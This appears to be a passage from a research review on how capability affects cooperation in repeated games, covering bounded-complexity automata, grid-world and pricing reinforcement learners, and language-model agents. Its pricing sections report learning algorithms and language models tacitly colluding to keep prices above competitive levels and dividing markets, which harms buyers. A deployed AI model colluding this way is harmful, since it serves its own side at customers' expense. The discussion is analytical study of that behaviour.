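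The effect of network size also depended on the game in simulated evolution. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, let populations of 50 small neural networks evolve for 50,000 generations while playing repeated games. Mutations could add or remove units, and each unit carried a small penalty. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations with larger networks cooperated less, with a correlation of −0.23. In the snowdrift game, which has the same order of payoffs as chicken, they cooperated more, but the correlation of 0.009 was too small to matter in practice.

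A network with no hidden units could either always cooperate or always defect. Both options were equally simple, so their difficulty can't explain this pattern as it might explain the 2017 results. Larger networks could respond to the other player's past moves. Some of the responsive strategies that evolved were friendly, such as copying the partner's last move, and others were exploitative, such as cooperating at first and then switching to defection. As a result, populations with larger networks varied more in how much they cooperated. Because selection determined the size of the networks, the correlations don't show what would happen if an experimenter enlarged them.

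Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, varied network size directly. They placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours at every step. Cooperating and defecting were each a single move, so neither took skill to carry out. When the agents explored little, those with larger networks cooperated more, as did those with larger stores of experience. When the agents explored a lot, cooperation fell to similarly low levels regardless of network size.

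Extra capacity can therefore raise cooperation even when cooperating is no harder to carry out than defecting. The agents in this experiment could see their own and their neighbours' previous moves, and a larger network may have helped them respond to those moves. The agents also all shared one network. Weng and Lee argue that cooperation collapses when that network has to learn conflicting lessons from many agents, and a larger network may handle more of them. The experiment is a poor match for Gathering and Wolfpack, where each agent had its own network, but it does show that an effect of network size does not establish that one option was harder to carry out.

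### Testing the explanation directly

Leibo and colleagues inferred the difficulty of each behaviour from the rules of the games and from the results they wanted to explain. They did not measure how large a network an agent needs to tag, gather peacefully, hunt alone or hunt with a partner. No one seems to have tested this directly since, though the methods exist.

One approach is to make the hard behaviour easy and see whether the effect of network size disappears. In Gathering, a researcher could add an action that automatically aims at a visible rival and fires. If small networks attack less because they can't aim, they should then attack about as often as large ones. Easier aiming would also raise the average gain from attacking for all agents, so the researcher should shorten the removal time to compensate. In the toy example, an attacker that always succeeds but removes its rival for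 15 steps gains as much per attack, on average, as one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time and removes its rival for 25.

The equivalent in Wolfpack would be to add an arrow pointing to the partner on each wolf's screen. Wolves with small networks should then hunt together more often, and the gap between them and wolves with large networks should shrink. Unlike a wider capture radius, the arrow would leave the rewards unchanged.

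An experiment could also give agents in the same game different abilities. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) studied methods that reward fairness, using versions of familiar sequential dilemmas in which agents have unequal abilities or rewards. A similar design could pair an agent that aims automatically with one that has to learn to aim, and vary the size of each network.

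A more direct way to measure difficulty is to copy a trained policy into networks of several sizes. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) developed a method for this with deep Q-networks that played Atari games. The researchers record the images a trained network, the teacher, receives and the Q-values it produces as it plays. A new network, the student, then learns from these records to reproduce the teacher's preferences among the actions, so it doesn't have to discover anything by trial and error.

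A researcher could test this explanation in Gathering by copying an aggressive policy and a peaceful one into networks with 4, 8, 16 and 32 units per layer, then having every copy play against the same fixed opponents. If the explanation is right, the aggressive policy should lose its effectiveness before the peaceful one as the networks shrink. In Wolfpack, hunting together should need more units than hunting alone. *Proximal Policy Distillation* (2024) could serve as a template because its experiments copied every teacher into a smaller network, one of the same size and a larger one.

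Rusu and colleagues found that student networks trained to copy their teachers played about as well across ten games with one-fifteenth as many adjustable numbers. Earlier work had found that small networks trained from scratch did considerably worse. Rusu and colleagues suggest that a Q-learning agent needs spare capacity because it must represent a series of different policies on the way to the final one. A small network may therefore be able to hold a policy that it could never have learned by itself, which limits what copying can show about the capacity needed for learning.

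A tagging policy might fit easily into a small network even if Leibo and colleagues are right, because their claim is about the size an agent needs to learn one. A researcher would also have to train networks of each size from scratch against a fixed opponent and record how long they took to reach a given success rate. Giving small networks a copied tagging policy and letting them continue learning would help too. If they kept tagging, the obstacle was learning to tag in the first place. If they stopped, either tagging didn't increase their reward or they couldn't maintain the skill as their opponent adapted.

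Network size is also only a rough measure of a policy's complexity. *Consolidation via Policy Information Regularization in Deep RL for Multi-Agent Games* (2020) instead limits how much information a policy may use, and environments with fairly similar set-ups needed different amounts. In Gathering, such a limit should suppress tagging before apple collection suffers.

Any of these tests would need many training runs at each size. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) studied agents that could punish each other and found much greater uncertainty about the final level of cooperation with 64 units than with 128. If small networks in Gathering are similarly erratic, a few runs could show a difference in average aggression that more runs would shrink or reverse.

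## Repeated prisoner's dilemma when complicated strategies carry a charge

Leibo and colleagues let their agents use every unit of their networks without penalty. Three decades earlier, game theorists had begun to study what happens when players can't use strategies above a certain size, or lose some of their payoff for using them. Much of this work concerns the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating and defecting are single moves that take no skill. Deciding when to make each move is harder and can take a lot of memory.

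### Defection in a game with a known end

Suppose two players play exactly 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and both know the number in advance. The payoffs are the same as before, with 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when one exploits the other. In the last round there are no later rounds to affect, so both defect, as they would in a single game. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in round 99 as well. The same reasoning applies to round 98, and so on back to the start. By this argument, called backward induction, each player defects in every round and earns 100 points, while steady cooperation would have earned each of them 300.

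Halpern and Pass (2014) note in *Algorithmic Rationality* that people in experiments quite often cooperate throughout the game, and that it is hard to call them irrational when they do so much better than players who always defect.

Backward induction assumes that players can use any strategy, including one that reacts differently to every possible history. Neyman remarks in his survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that the number of strategies for 100 rounds has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. No real player could choose freely among them all, so it makes sense to ask what happens when players are limited to simpler ones.

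### Strategies as small machines

The usual model of a limited player is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. In each state the machine always makes the same move, and a rule determines the next state from the current state and the other player's latest move. A machine's size is its number of states. Its only memory is its current state, so a larger machine can keep track of more.

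A machine that plays tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, needs two states, "cooperate" and "defect". It starts in "cooperate". After each round, its next state is "cooperate" if the other player cooperated and "defect" if the other player defected. The machine therefore keeps cooperating as long as its partner does, punishes a defection in the next round, and forgives as soon as the partner cooperates again.

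A machine that always cooperates or always defects needs only one state. Longer punishments take more states. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes a machine that punishes a defection for three rounds before cooperating again. It needs four states, one for cooperating and one for each round of punishment.

### How a limit makes cooperation possible

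Consider a player whose partner uses tit-for-tat for 100 rounds. Cooperating throughout earns 3 points per round, or 300 in total. If the player defects once in the middle and then goes back to cooperating, it earns 4 points in the first of those rounds and 0 in the second, when the partner retaliates. That makes 4 points over two rounds instead of 6. Defecting for longer adds to the loss, because each further round of mutual defection earns 1 instead of 3. Defecting in both of the last two rounds earns 4 + 1 = 5 points, still less than 6.

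The only profitable deviation is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, when tit-for-tat has no chance to retaliate. This earns 301 points, a gain of 1.

To defect only in round 100, a machine must count the rounds, because its partner cooperates in every earlier round and the partner's moves therefore don't show when the last round has arrived. Counting takes 100 states, one for each round. A machine with fewer states would return to an earlier one by round 100 and loop, so it couldn't defect in round 100 without also defecting sooner.

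If neither player can use more than 99 states, two tit-for-tat players are therefore in a Nash equilibrium and cooperate to the end. But if the limit is one state, players can't retaliate, so each does best to defect in every round.

Like a limit on the number of states, a charge for each state can remove the advantage of counting rounds. The counting machine has 98 more states than tit-for-tat and gains 1 point, so a charge above 1/98 of a point per state outweighs the gain. Over 1,000 rounds, a charge above 1/998 of a point would be enough, because the machine needs 1,000 states to gain the same 1 point in the last round.

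Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, proved that cooperation can survive even when the machines are large enough to count the rounds. He restates the theorem in his survey. For any whole number k, and any number of rounds T that is large enough for that k, if both machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, the game has an equilibrium in which average payoffs come within 1/k of those from full cooperation. With k = 3, for example, the machines may have up to T^3 states.

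Plain tit-for-tat can't support such an equilibrium, because players with that many states would count the rounds and defect in the last one. Halpern and Pass explain that in the equilibria that do work, the players begin with a short series of random moves that each must remember later. Remembering these moves takes up many of the states they could otherwise use to count rounds. Halpern and Pass doubt that this explains why people cooperate, since the strategies are complicated and need large machines.

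A more general version of the theorem shows that limiting one player's machine is enough, however large the other's is. But Neyman's survey also shows that the effect disappears if the size of both machines grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The equilibria are then the same as for players with no limit, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect in every round. For 100 rounds, a machine with 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 states, or about 10³⁰, could carry out any strategy, because it would have one state for each sequence of its partner's moves that it could have seen before choosing its own.

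More capacity therefore doesn't consistently increase or decrease cooperation in this game. One-state players can only defect in equilibrium. Players with somewhat more capacity can cooperate, and so can players with far more if the game is long enough, but players with no effective limit defect. A limit doesn't guarantee cooperation either, because if one player always defects, the other can do no better than to defect too, whatever the size of their machines.

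The choice of available strategies may also explain part of tit-for-tat's reputation. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod had computer programs play the repeated game against one another, tit-for-tat did exceptionally well. Nachbar, in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, attributes the success of cooperation in Axelrod's simulated evolution to its limited set of strategies, which left many cooperative equilibria and none of pure defection. In Nachbar's simulations of a game with a fixed number of rounds, exploiters eventually wiped out cooperation, though partial cooperation could last a long time first.

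### The punishing state that nobody uses

The charge that makes counting unprofitable also creates a problem for tit-for-tat. When two tit-for-tat players meet, both cooperate in every round and neither enters its "defect" state. A player who drops that state always cooperates, still earns 300 points, and is charged for one state instead of two. But its partner can now defect without being punished and earn 400. The exploited player then gets nothing, so its best reply is to defect as well. Both players end up with one-state machines that always defect, earning 100 points each.

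Rubinstein studied this problem in a game that never ends, where each player cares about its average payoff. Without a charge for states, the game has many equilibria, including full cooperation. He then added a charge too small to outweigh any difference in average payoff, so players prefer a smaller machine only when it earns as much as a larger one. Even so, two tit-for-tat players are no longer in equilibrium, because each can drop a state without lowering its payoff. Rubinstein compares the loss of unused states to the decay of institutions and human abilities that aren't used regularly.

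A machine can avoid the problem by using its punishing state at the start. Suppose both machines start in the "defect" state and each moves to "cooperate" only after the other has defected. If one later defects, the other returns to "defect" and stays there until the first defects again. Both machines defect in the first round and cooperate in the other 99, earning 1 + 297 = 298 points each.

Neither state is now superfluous. Against this machine, a player who always cooperates earns nothing, because its partner never leaves the "defect" state. A player who always defects gets 1 and 4 in turn, or 250 points in all. The only way to earn more than 298 is to play along until the last round and then defect, which takes 99 states and gains 1 point. The effect of the charge depends on its size:

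- Below 1/97 of a point per state, counting to the last round is worthwhile, and this pair of machines is not an equilibrium.
- Between 1/97 and 48 points, neither player can gain by changing its machine, and they cooperate from round 2.
- Above 48 points, even the second state costs more than it earns, and each player prefers to defect with a single state.

Rubinstein gives an example of this kind but doesn't accept it as a solution, because it works only if players choose their machines once and keep them. After the first round, the punishing state is no longer needed, and a player would rather drop it because every state in its machine lowers its payoff in each round. Rubinstein therefore requires that no player want to change its machine at any point in the game, which makes steady cooperation impossible.

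The players can still do better than constant defection by taking turns exploiting each other. For example, one defects in odd rounds while the other cooperates, and they swap roles in even rounds. Each averages 2 points per round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation and 1 for steady defection. This arrangement survives the charge for complexity because each machine already uses its "defect" state every other round. If its partner defects when it should cooperate, the machine stays in its "defect" state, so punishment requires no extra state.

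Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, went back to the weaker condition, where players choose their machines at the start. For symmetric games with two moves, they found that equilibrium payoffs must lie on one of the two diagonals of the payoff table. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players can mix rounds of mutual cooperation with rounds of mutual defection, or they can take turns exploiting each other, but they can't combine the two patterns. If one player always cooperated and the other defected in every second round, their average payoffs would be 1.5 and 3.5. Both would do better than under constant defection, and the arrangement could be an equilibrium if states carried no charge. Even the smallest charge rules it out, which Rubinstein and Abreu call a striking discontinuity.

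### Making tit-for-tat free

Halpern and Pass avoid the problem of the unused state by penalizing different features of a strategy. In their model, players choose computer programs, and the payoff can depend on a program's running time, memory use or length. For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they assume that each player sees the other's previous moves at the start of every round, so tit-for-tat can copy the last move without storing anything. They penalize only memory use, so tit-for-tat is penalized no more than always cooperating, and a player gains nothing by giving up the ability to punish.

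Counting rounds still takes memory. Halpern and Pass use payoffs under which a last-round defection gains 2 points, and they discount a reward in round m by δᵐ, where δ is a discount factor between 0.5 and 1. In a game of N rounds, with N above 2, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium if the charge for using memory is at least

2δᴺ

This is the discounted value of defecting in the last round. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is about 0.70 points in a game of 10 rounds and about 0.00005 in a game of 100, so any positive charge is enough in a sufficiently long game.

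A program could also avoid using memory by defecting at random. But without counting rounds, it can't distinguish the last round from earlier ones, so it is at least as likely to defect too soon, when tit-for-tat can still retaliate, as in the last round. Halpern and Pass show that this loses more than it gains on average.

They also consider a game in which only one player is charged for memory. That player uses tit-for-tat, and the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. With the payoffs of the 100-round example, the player who isn't charged would earn 301 points and the other 297. Greater capability leads to one defection here, and both players cooperate in the other 99 rounds.

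One weakness of this equilibrium is that always cooperating also carries no charge and earns just as much against tit-for-tat, so a player gains nothing by keeping the ability to punish. If reading the other player's last move carried even a small charge, the player would do better to ignore it, and the argument about the unused state would apply again.

Halpern and Pass admit that charging for complexity can explain almost anything, since any set of strategies that computers can carry out becomes the best choice if all the alternatives carry a high enough charge. Their explanation of cooperation therefore depends on the assumption that players are charged for counting rounds but not for copying the other player's last move. They suggest testing this by showing people the number of rounds left and seeing whether they play differently. If they do, remembering the round number was probably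 a burden.

The four strategies in the 100-round game differ as follows:

| Strategy | Points against tit-for-tat | States | Needs memory if the game shows the last move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 103 | 1 | No |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 1 | No |
| Tit-for-tat | 300 | 2 | No |
| Cooperate, then defect in round 100 | 301 | 100 | Yes |

A charge favours simpler strategies, but which strategies count as simpler depends on what is charged for. Charging for memory protects cooperation if only the strategy of defecting at the end needs memory. Charging for every state also prevents defection at the end, but it removes the threat of punishment that makes defecting earlier unprofitable. If behaviours that are harder to implement in the grid worlds also need more complicated policies, a charge should reduce tagging in Gathering and joint hunting in Wolfpack, whereas larger networks increased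 both.

### Charging language models for what they write

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) simulated five small language models acting as agents for 30 rounds. Each agent starts with a stock of energy and spends some of it on every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates. In each round an agent can attempt a job, donate energy to another agent, or do nothing. The jobs are exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, and agents that correctly answer the same question split the reward. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down until another agent donates some.

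The researchers told each agent to maximise its own energy in the competitive condition and the total energy of all the agents in the cooperative condition.

The simulation has a "size penalty", but this is not a charge for complicated strategies. It makes each token more expensive for a larger model:

energy cost = 0.015 × (number of tokens) × (model size)^0.5

Three of the models have a size of 4, meaning roughly four billion adjustable numbers, and the other two have sizes of 8 and 9. A model of size 4 uses 30 units of energy per thousand tokens, and the model of size 9 uses 45. A model that reasons at length before following a simple rule therefore uses more energy than a model of the same size that carries out a complicated plan in a few words.

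To remove the penalty, Hansen and colleagues set the exponent to zero, so that every model had the same charge of 15 units per thousand tokens. This also lowered the charge for every model, by half for the small models and by two-thirds for the largest.

| | Penalty, competitive | Penalty, cooperative | No penalty, competitive | No penalty, cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdowns | Both larger models in every run | Both larger models in every run, two small ones in some | None | None |
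| Donations | None | About 12 per run to the larger models | None | None |
| Job collisions per run | 12.8 | 8.6 | 19.2 | 20.0 |

A job collision occurs when several agents attempt the same job in one round. Collisions became more common without the penalty, even in the cooperative condition, partly because all five agents stayed active and almost always attempted jobs. Hansen and colleagues also suggest that agents with plenty of energy have less need to avoid one another.

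The agents had mostly used donations to revive agents that had shut down, and without the penalty no agent shut down, so the end of donations doesn't show that they had become more selfish. Because removing the penalty also lowered the overall charge for tokens, the experiment can't separate the effect of equal charges from the effect of lower ones. Testing a uniform charge of 30 or 45 units per thousand tokens would have helped to distinguish them.

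The donations may not even have helped the group. In the competitive condition, where nobody donated, the two larger models earned only 0.55 and 0.38 units of energy for each unit they spent. Reviving such an agent probably lowers the group's total energy, which the agents were instructed to maximise. Some of the small models that donated ran out of energy themselves.

The penalty also seems to have had little effect on how much the models wrote. In the competitive condition, dividing the energy each agent spent per round by its energy charge per token gives about 10,000 tokens for the largest model with the penalty and about 10,200 without it. For the other four models, the difference is less than 6 per cent. The agents had information about the charge, but they did not write noticeably less when it was two or three times as high. The players in Rubinstein's theory would have switched to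 a simpler machine. These models had no further training in which to learn shorter reasoning, so the charge mainly determined which of them had enough energy to stay active.

Hansen and colleagues ran each condition only five times, and they warn that different wording or other models could change the results. Their largest model was small by the standards of 2026, and a more capable one might well adjust its reasoning to the charge.

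## Pricing algorithms: whether better learners collude more

Sellers who compete on price face a social dilemma. Each earns more if they all charge high prices than if they all charge low ones, but each can gain by undercutting the others. Keeping prices high is therefore cooperation among the sellers, at their customers' expense, and undercutting is defection. Economists call this kind of cooperation collusion, or tacit collusion when the sellers never discuss it.

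### A market with two sellers

Much of the research uses one simple market. Two sellers offer slightly different products, each of which costs 1 to make, and every buyer chooses one product or neither. A lower price attracts more buyers, but not all of them. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first seller's share of potential buyers is

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

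and its profit is that share times (p₁ − 1). In a single round, the Nash equilibrium is for both to charge 1.473, the competitive price. They would earn the most together at 1.925, the monopoly price. With only these two prices to choose from, the formula gives the following profits:

| | Rival charges 1.925 | Rival charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.118 |
| Seller charges 1.473 | 0.368 | 0.223 |

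This is a prisoner's dilemma, with greed of 0.031 and fear of 0.105. Greed is larger when sellers can also choose prices in between, because the best reply to a price of 1.925 is about 1.66, which earns 0.41.

At the competitive price, 94 of every 100 potential buyers buy something, compared with 73 at the monopoly price, which is 31 per cent higher. Moving from the competitive to the monopoly price costs buyers 0.39, by the standard measure of what they gain from this type of market, and earns the two sellers 0.23 together. Cooperation between the sellers therefore does more harm than good overall. In a social dilemma, "cooperation" refers only to the players' interests, so more cooperation among capable agents may harm everyone else.

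### Learning to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tests two Q-learning algorithms in this market. Each used a table of Q-values and learned independently, with no information about demand and no way to communicate. Each seller could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Its memory held only both sellers' prices from the previous round, so it could face 15 × 15 = 225 situations, and its table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells.

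Only one cell changes per round, so learning is slow. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, a seller still chose its price at random about 14 per cent of the time after half a million rounds, and about 2 per cent of the time after a million. They treated learning as complete when neither seller's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds. This took from about 400,000 to several million rounds, depending on how quickly the random choices declined.

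To measure the result, they used a profit gain index:

(profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit. If the competitive profit is 0.22 and the monopoly profit is 0.34, a profit of 0.32 gives 0.10 ÷ 0.12 = 0.83. The sellers averaged 0.85 over 1,000 sessions in the main setting, and between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of learning rates and exploration schedules. The average was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

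The index can make prices look higher than they are. If both sellers charge 1.70, halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, the index is already 0.71. A score above zero also doesn't prove that the sellers have learned anything, since sellers that choose prices at random score about 0.4, according to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026).

Calvano and colleagues tested what kept prices high. After training, they forced one seller to undercut for a single round and then let both follow their learned policies. When both had been charging 1.78, the other seller responded by cutting its price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54. The seller that had undercut also kept its price low in that round. Both then gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds.

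In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced undercut lowered the seller's total discounted profit, typically by 3 to 4 per cent. The market formula shows why. The best undercut from 1.78 raises a seller's profit from 0.323 to about 0.355 for one round, a gain of 0.032. If both sellers then charge 1.54, the one that undercut earns 0.250, which is 0.073 less than before the undercut. This loss, from the first round of punishment alone, is more than twice the gain.

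A simpler version of this policy is known from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that its most successful pricing algorithms learned "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. If one player defects against a cooperator, the cooperator switches to defection and the defector defects again. Both then do badly, so both switch back to cooperation. The policy needs only the previous round's moves, which these sellers already see.

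The sellers learned strategies specific to their partners. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with new partners, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

### Punishment or incomplete learning?

High prices may also persist because the algorithms have never learned that undercutting is profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learners with limited exploration can get stuck at high prices in this way. The paper calls this "spurious" collusion, and reserves "genuine" for collusion sustained by a system of rewards and punishments.

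The two-price market above shows another way this can happen. Suppose neither seller has any memory, so neither can punish. Both have been charging 1.925 and value that price at 0.337. One tries 1.473 and earns 0.368, and soon both charge it and earn 0.223. The low price loses value in their tables, while the high price keeps its old value of 0.337 because neither seller is charging it. Eventually the high price looks better again, and if both sellers switch back at about the same time, each earns 0.337 as before.

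If a seller could calculate what the high price would have earned against a low-priced rival, it would correct its estimate of the high price's value to 0.118 and stay at the low price. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) uses this mechanism to explain simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes. In those simulations, sellers that updated only the estimated value of the price they had just charged ended with high prices, while sellers that updated the estimates for every price ended at the low one.

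*Algorithmic Collusion*, a study of sellers that run price experiments in real time, reports that algorithms can reach the full monopoly outcome even if they ignore their rivals' prices, provided the experiments are informative enough. *Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) attributes some apparent collusion to insufficient exploration and argues that more sophisticated algorithms might compete harder.

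Calvano and colleagues tested whether their sellers still kept prices high when punishment was impossible or mattered little. Without memory, a seller can't respond to an undercut, and the profit gain was only slightly above what the coarse price grid alone would produce. With a discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95, future punishment matters little, and the gain fell to 0.16. Rounding the competitive price up to the next price on the grid would give about 0.12.

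They also calculated each trained seller's best reply to its rival. In about half the sessions, both sellers were already playing a best reply in the situations that actually arose. On average, a seller could have gained only 0.2 per cent by switching to its best reply. Profits also tended to be highest when exploration was extensive, which is hard to explain if the high profits came from too little exploration.

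This is good evidence of genuine collusion in their main setting, but it doesn't necessarily apply to others. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues later acknowledged in *Algorithmic collusion* (2023) that learning algorithms sometimes reach high prices even where collusion is impossible by design.

*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) cites work by Epivent and Lambin in which algorithms punished price rises as well as price cuts, even when they had learned prices below the competitive level. What looks like punishment for undercutting may therefore be a general reaction to any unexpected price. That reaction can still deter undercutting, but calculating what an undercut earns is better evidence of deterrence than the reaction's resemblance to punishment.

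Adding exploration doesn't show whether collusion is genuine or spurious either. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, describes experiments in which Q-learners with enough random exploration did not collude. Such exploration gives sellers more chances to discover that undercutting is profitable, but it also makes cooperation harder to learn. As Frick points out, a collusive policy can't be the best reply to a rival that prices at random, because that rival won't punish undercutting. Heavy exploration would therefore lower prices in either case.

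### Table-based learners against deep learners

Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether more advanced algorithms learn to collude better than simple tables do, using the same market and the same 15 prices. They compared table-based Q-learning with two methods that use neural networks. The first, the deep Q-network, is the design used in Gathering and Wolfpack. The second, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the probability of each action directly, in small steps. Each algorithm played against a copy of itself in 20 runs.

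They repeated the comparison in two other markets where buyers always prefer the cheaper seller, one of which also limits how much each seller can supply. The approximate profit gains were:

| Market | Table-based | Deep Q-network | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two differentiated products | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cheapest seller takes all buyers | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Cheapest seller first, limited supply | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

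The more sophisticated algorithms earned less in all three markets, and in the first their prices clustered near the competitive level.

Deng and colleagues then paired a trained table-based seller, which no longer learned, with a new deep learner. The table-based seller kept its price at around 1.75 to 1.8, while the deep learner settled near 1.6. The deep learner's profit gain was mostly above 1, meaning it earned more than its share of the monopoly profit, and the table-based seller's was around 0. The better learner defected against a weaker partner, a situation that the 2017 experiments with equal networks apparently did not cover.

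At least some of the high prices behind the table-based sellers' score of 0.6 were probably spurious. If their policies had punished undercutting as effectively as those in the 2020 experiment, the newcomer couldn't have profited so much from undercutting them.

Frick tested a third deep method, soft actor-critic, in the market with two differentiated products. In this method, one network estimates the value of each price, another chooses the price, and the choices remain partly random. The sellers could charge any price within a range instead of choosing from 15 prices. After 50,000 rounds, the average profit gain over 100 runs was about 0.3, which is below the score for random pricing.

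Some of these sellers had nevertheless learned to punish undercutting. Undercutting for one round was unprofitable in 36 per cent of Frick's tests, compared with more than 95 per cent of Calvano and colleagues' tests. When it was profitable, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a per cent. Soft actor-critic learned about twenty times faster than the tabular learners, but it ended with lower profits and punished less reliably. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) reports that deep Q-networks also learned to collude faster than tabular learners but ended up earning somewhat less.

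Frick reports that PPO reached a profit gain above 0.8 within about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices whatever the rival did, whereas Deng and colleagues found a gain near 0 after 100,000 rounds. The longer training may have given their sellers time to learn to undercut each other, but the set-ups also differed in other ways. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) found that both PPO and deep Q-networks could learn to charge prices above the competitive level. In *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), deep learners sometimes colluded and sometimes competed in the market with differentiated products.

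Deep learners have mostly priced lower than table-based ones in direct comparisons, but this doesn't show that greater capability causes lower prices. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, the table-based sellers trained for a million rounds and the deep learners for 100,000. The table-based sellers gradually stopped exploring, while PPO continued. The deep Q-network learned from random samples of stored experience, while the table-based sellers learned from each round as it happened. Deng and colleagues attribute much of the price difference to how the sellers used experience, because learning from consecutive rounds makes it easier to settle on a stable high price. The 2021 review cites an experiment in which adding stored experience to Q-learning somewhat reduced collusion.

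Comparing the table with the neural network doesn't test capacity, because a table with a cell for every situation and price can already represent any fixed rule for choosing among the 15 prices. The network learns faster because each experience also changes its estimates for similar prices.

The effect of memory is also hard to isolate. When Deng and colleagues let table-based sellers see the last two or three rounds instead of one, prices fell but stayed above the competitive level. But the table grew from 3,375 cells to about 760,000 and then 171 million, while training stayed at a million rounds. Most cells in the largest table never changed, so the lower prices may reflect poorer learning. Sellers that saw only their own last one or two prices charged close to the competitive price. They couldn't detect and punish a rival's price cut, but their tables were also much smaller, so incomplete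 learning was less likely.

Asker and colleagues' simulations come closer to isolating one ability, because their sellers differed in how much they learned from each round. The better-informed sellers charged less, but only because they had enough information about demand to calculate what other prices would have earned.

A better learner might first discover undercutting and only later learn the punishments that make it unprofitable, so prices would fall before they rose. Frick's sellers followed this path during training, as did those of Calvano and colleagues. If this is right, a comparison between two algorithms could find the better learner colluding more or less, depending on how far along this path each one is.

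### From simulations to real sellers

At one round an hour, a million rounds of learning would take 114 years, and Frick's 50,000 rounds would take almost six. The 2025 survey also found little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. Yet algorithmic pricing may already be raising prices. In a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, cited by Frick, margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but didn't change significantly when only one did. Collusion would produce this pattern, though margins alone aren't enough to establish how the algorithms produced it.

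Language models need no such training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices in simulated markets. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. The researchers identified concern about price wars as one cause. A Q-learner has to experience many rounds of low prices before it acts as if undercutting were costly, whereas a language model's training text presumably already includes accounts of price wars.

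Language models can also cooperate without setting prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), they chose how much of several goods to produce and divided the market among themselves. Tewolde and colleagues found that language models always defected in a dilemma played only once, but sellers who meet repeatedly have a reason to avoid starting a price war.

Fish and colleagues also found that small, seemingly harmless changes to the instructions substantially affected prices. Because the same model's prices can vary this much with no change in its capability, comparing a stronger and a weaker model under one set of instructions may partly measure how each responds to the wording.

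## Language models trained by reinforcement learning in repeated dilemmas

Fish and colleagues' language models set prices without any training in the market, but language models can also learn from the rewards of a repeated game, as the grid-world agents and the table-based sellers did. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several models this way. When each agent learned only for its own reward, all of them learned to defect. When the researchers added one term to the learning rule, most runs of a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) learned to cooperate, although the model was the same size as before. Earlier work with much smaller learners had identified both the problem and the remedy.

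### Learning with and without regard for the partner's learning

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had Q-learners play the repeated game against an unknown opponent. Every learner found the best way to play against a fixed tit-for-tat player. Learning was harder against another Q-learner, which kept changing and had no built-in tendency to encourage cooperation. The learners that did best saw a longer history of play, explored for longer and stored what they had learned in a table. They did better than the learners with recurrent networks, even though such networks can in theory remember events from any point in the past.

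Independent learners in repeated dilemmas commonly end up defecting, but not inevitably. Sandholm and Crites summarized their own results as mixed, although later papers often cite them as showing that independent learners end in constant defection. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learners that remember one round and play against copies of themselves can learn to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues' sellers learned to cooperate in a similar way when setting prices.

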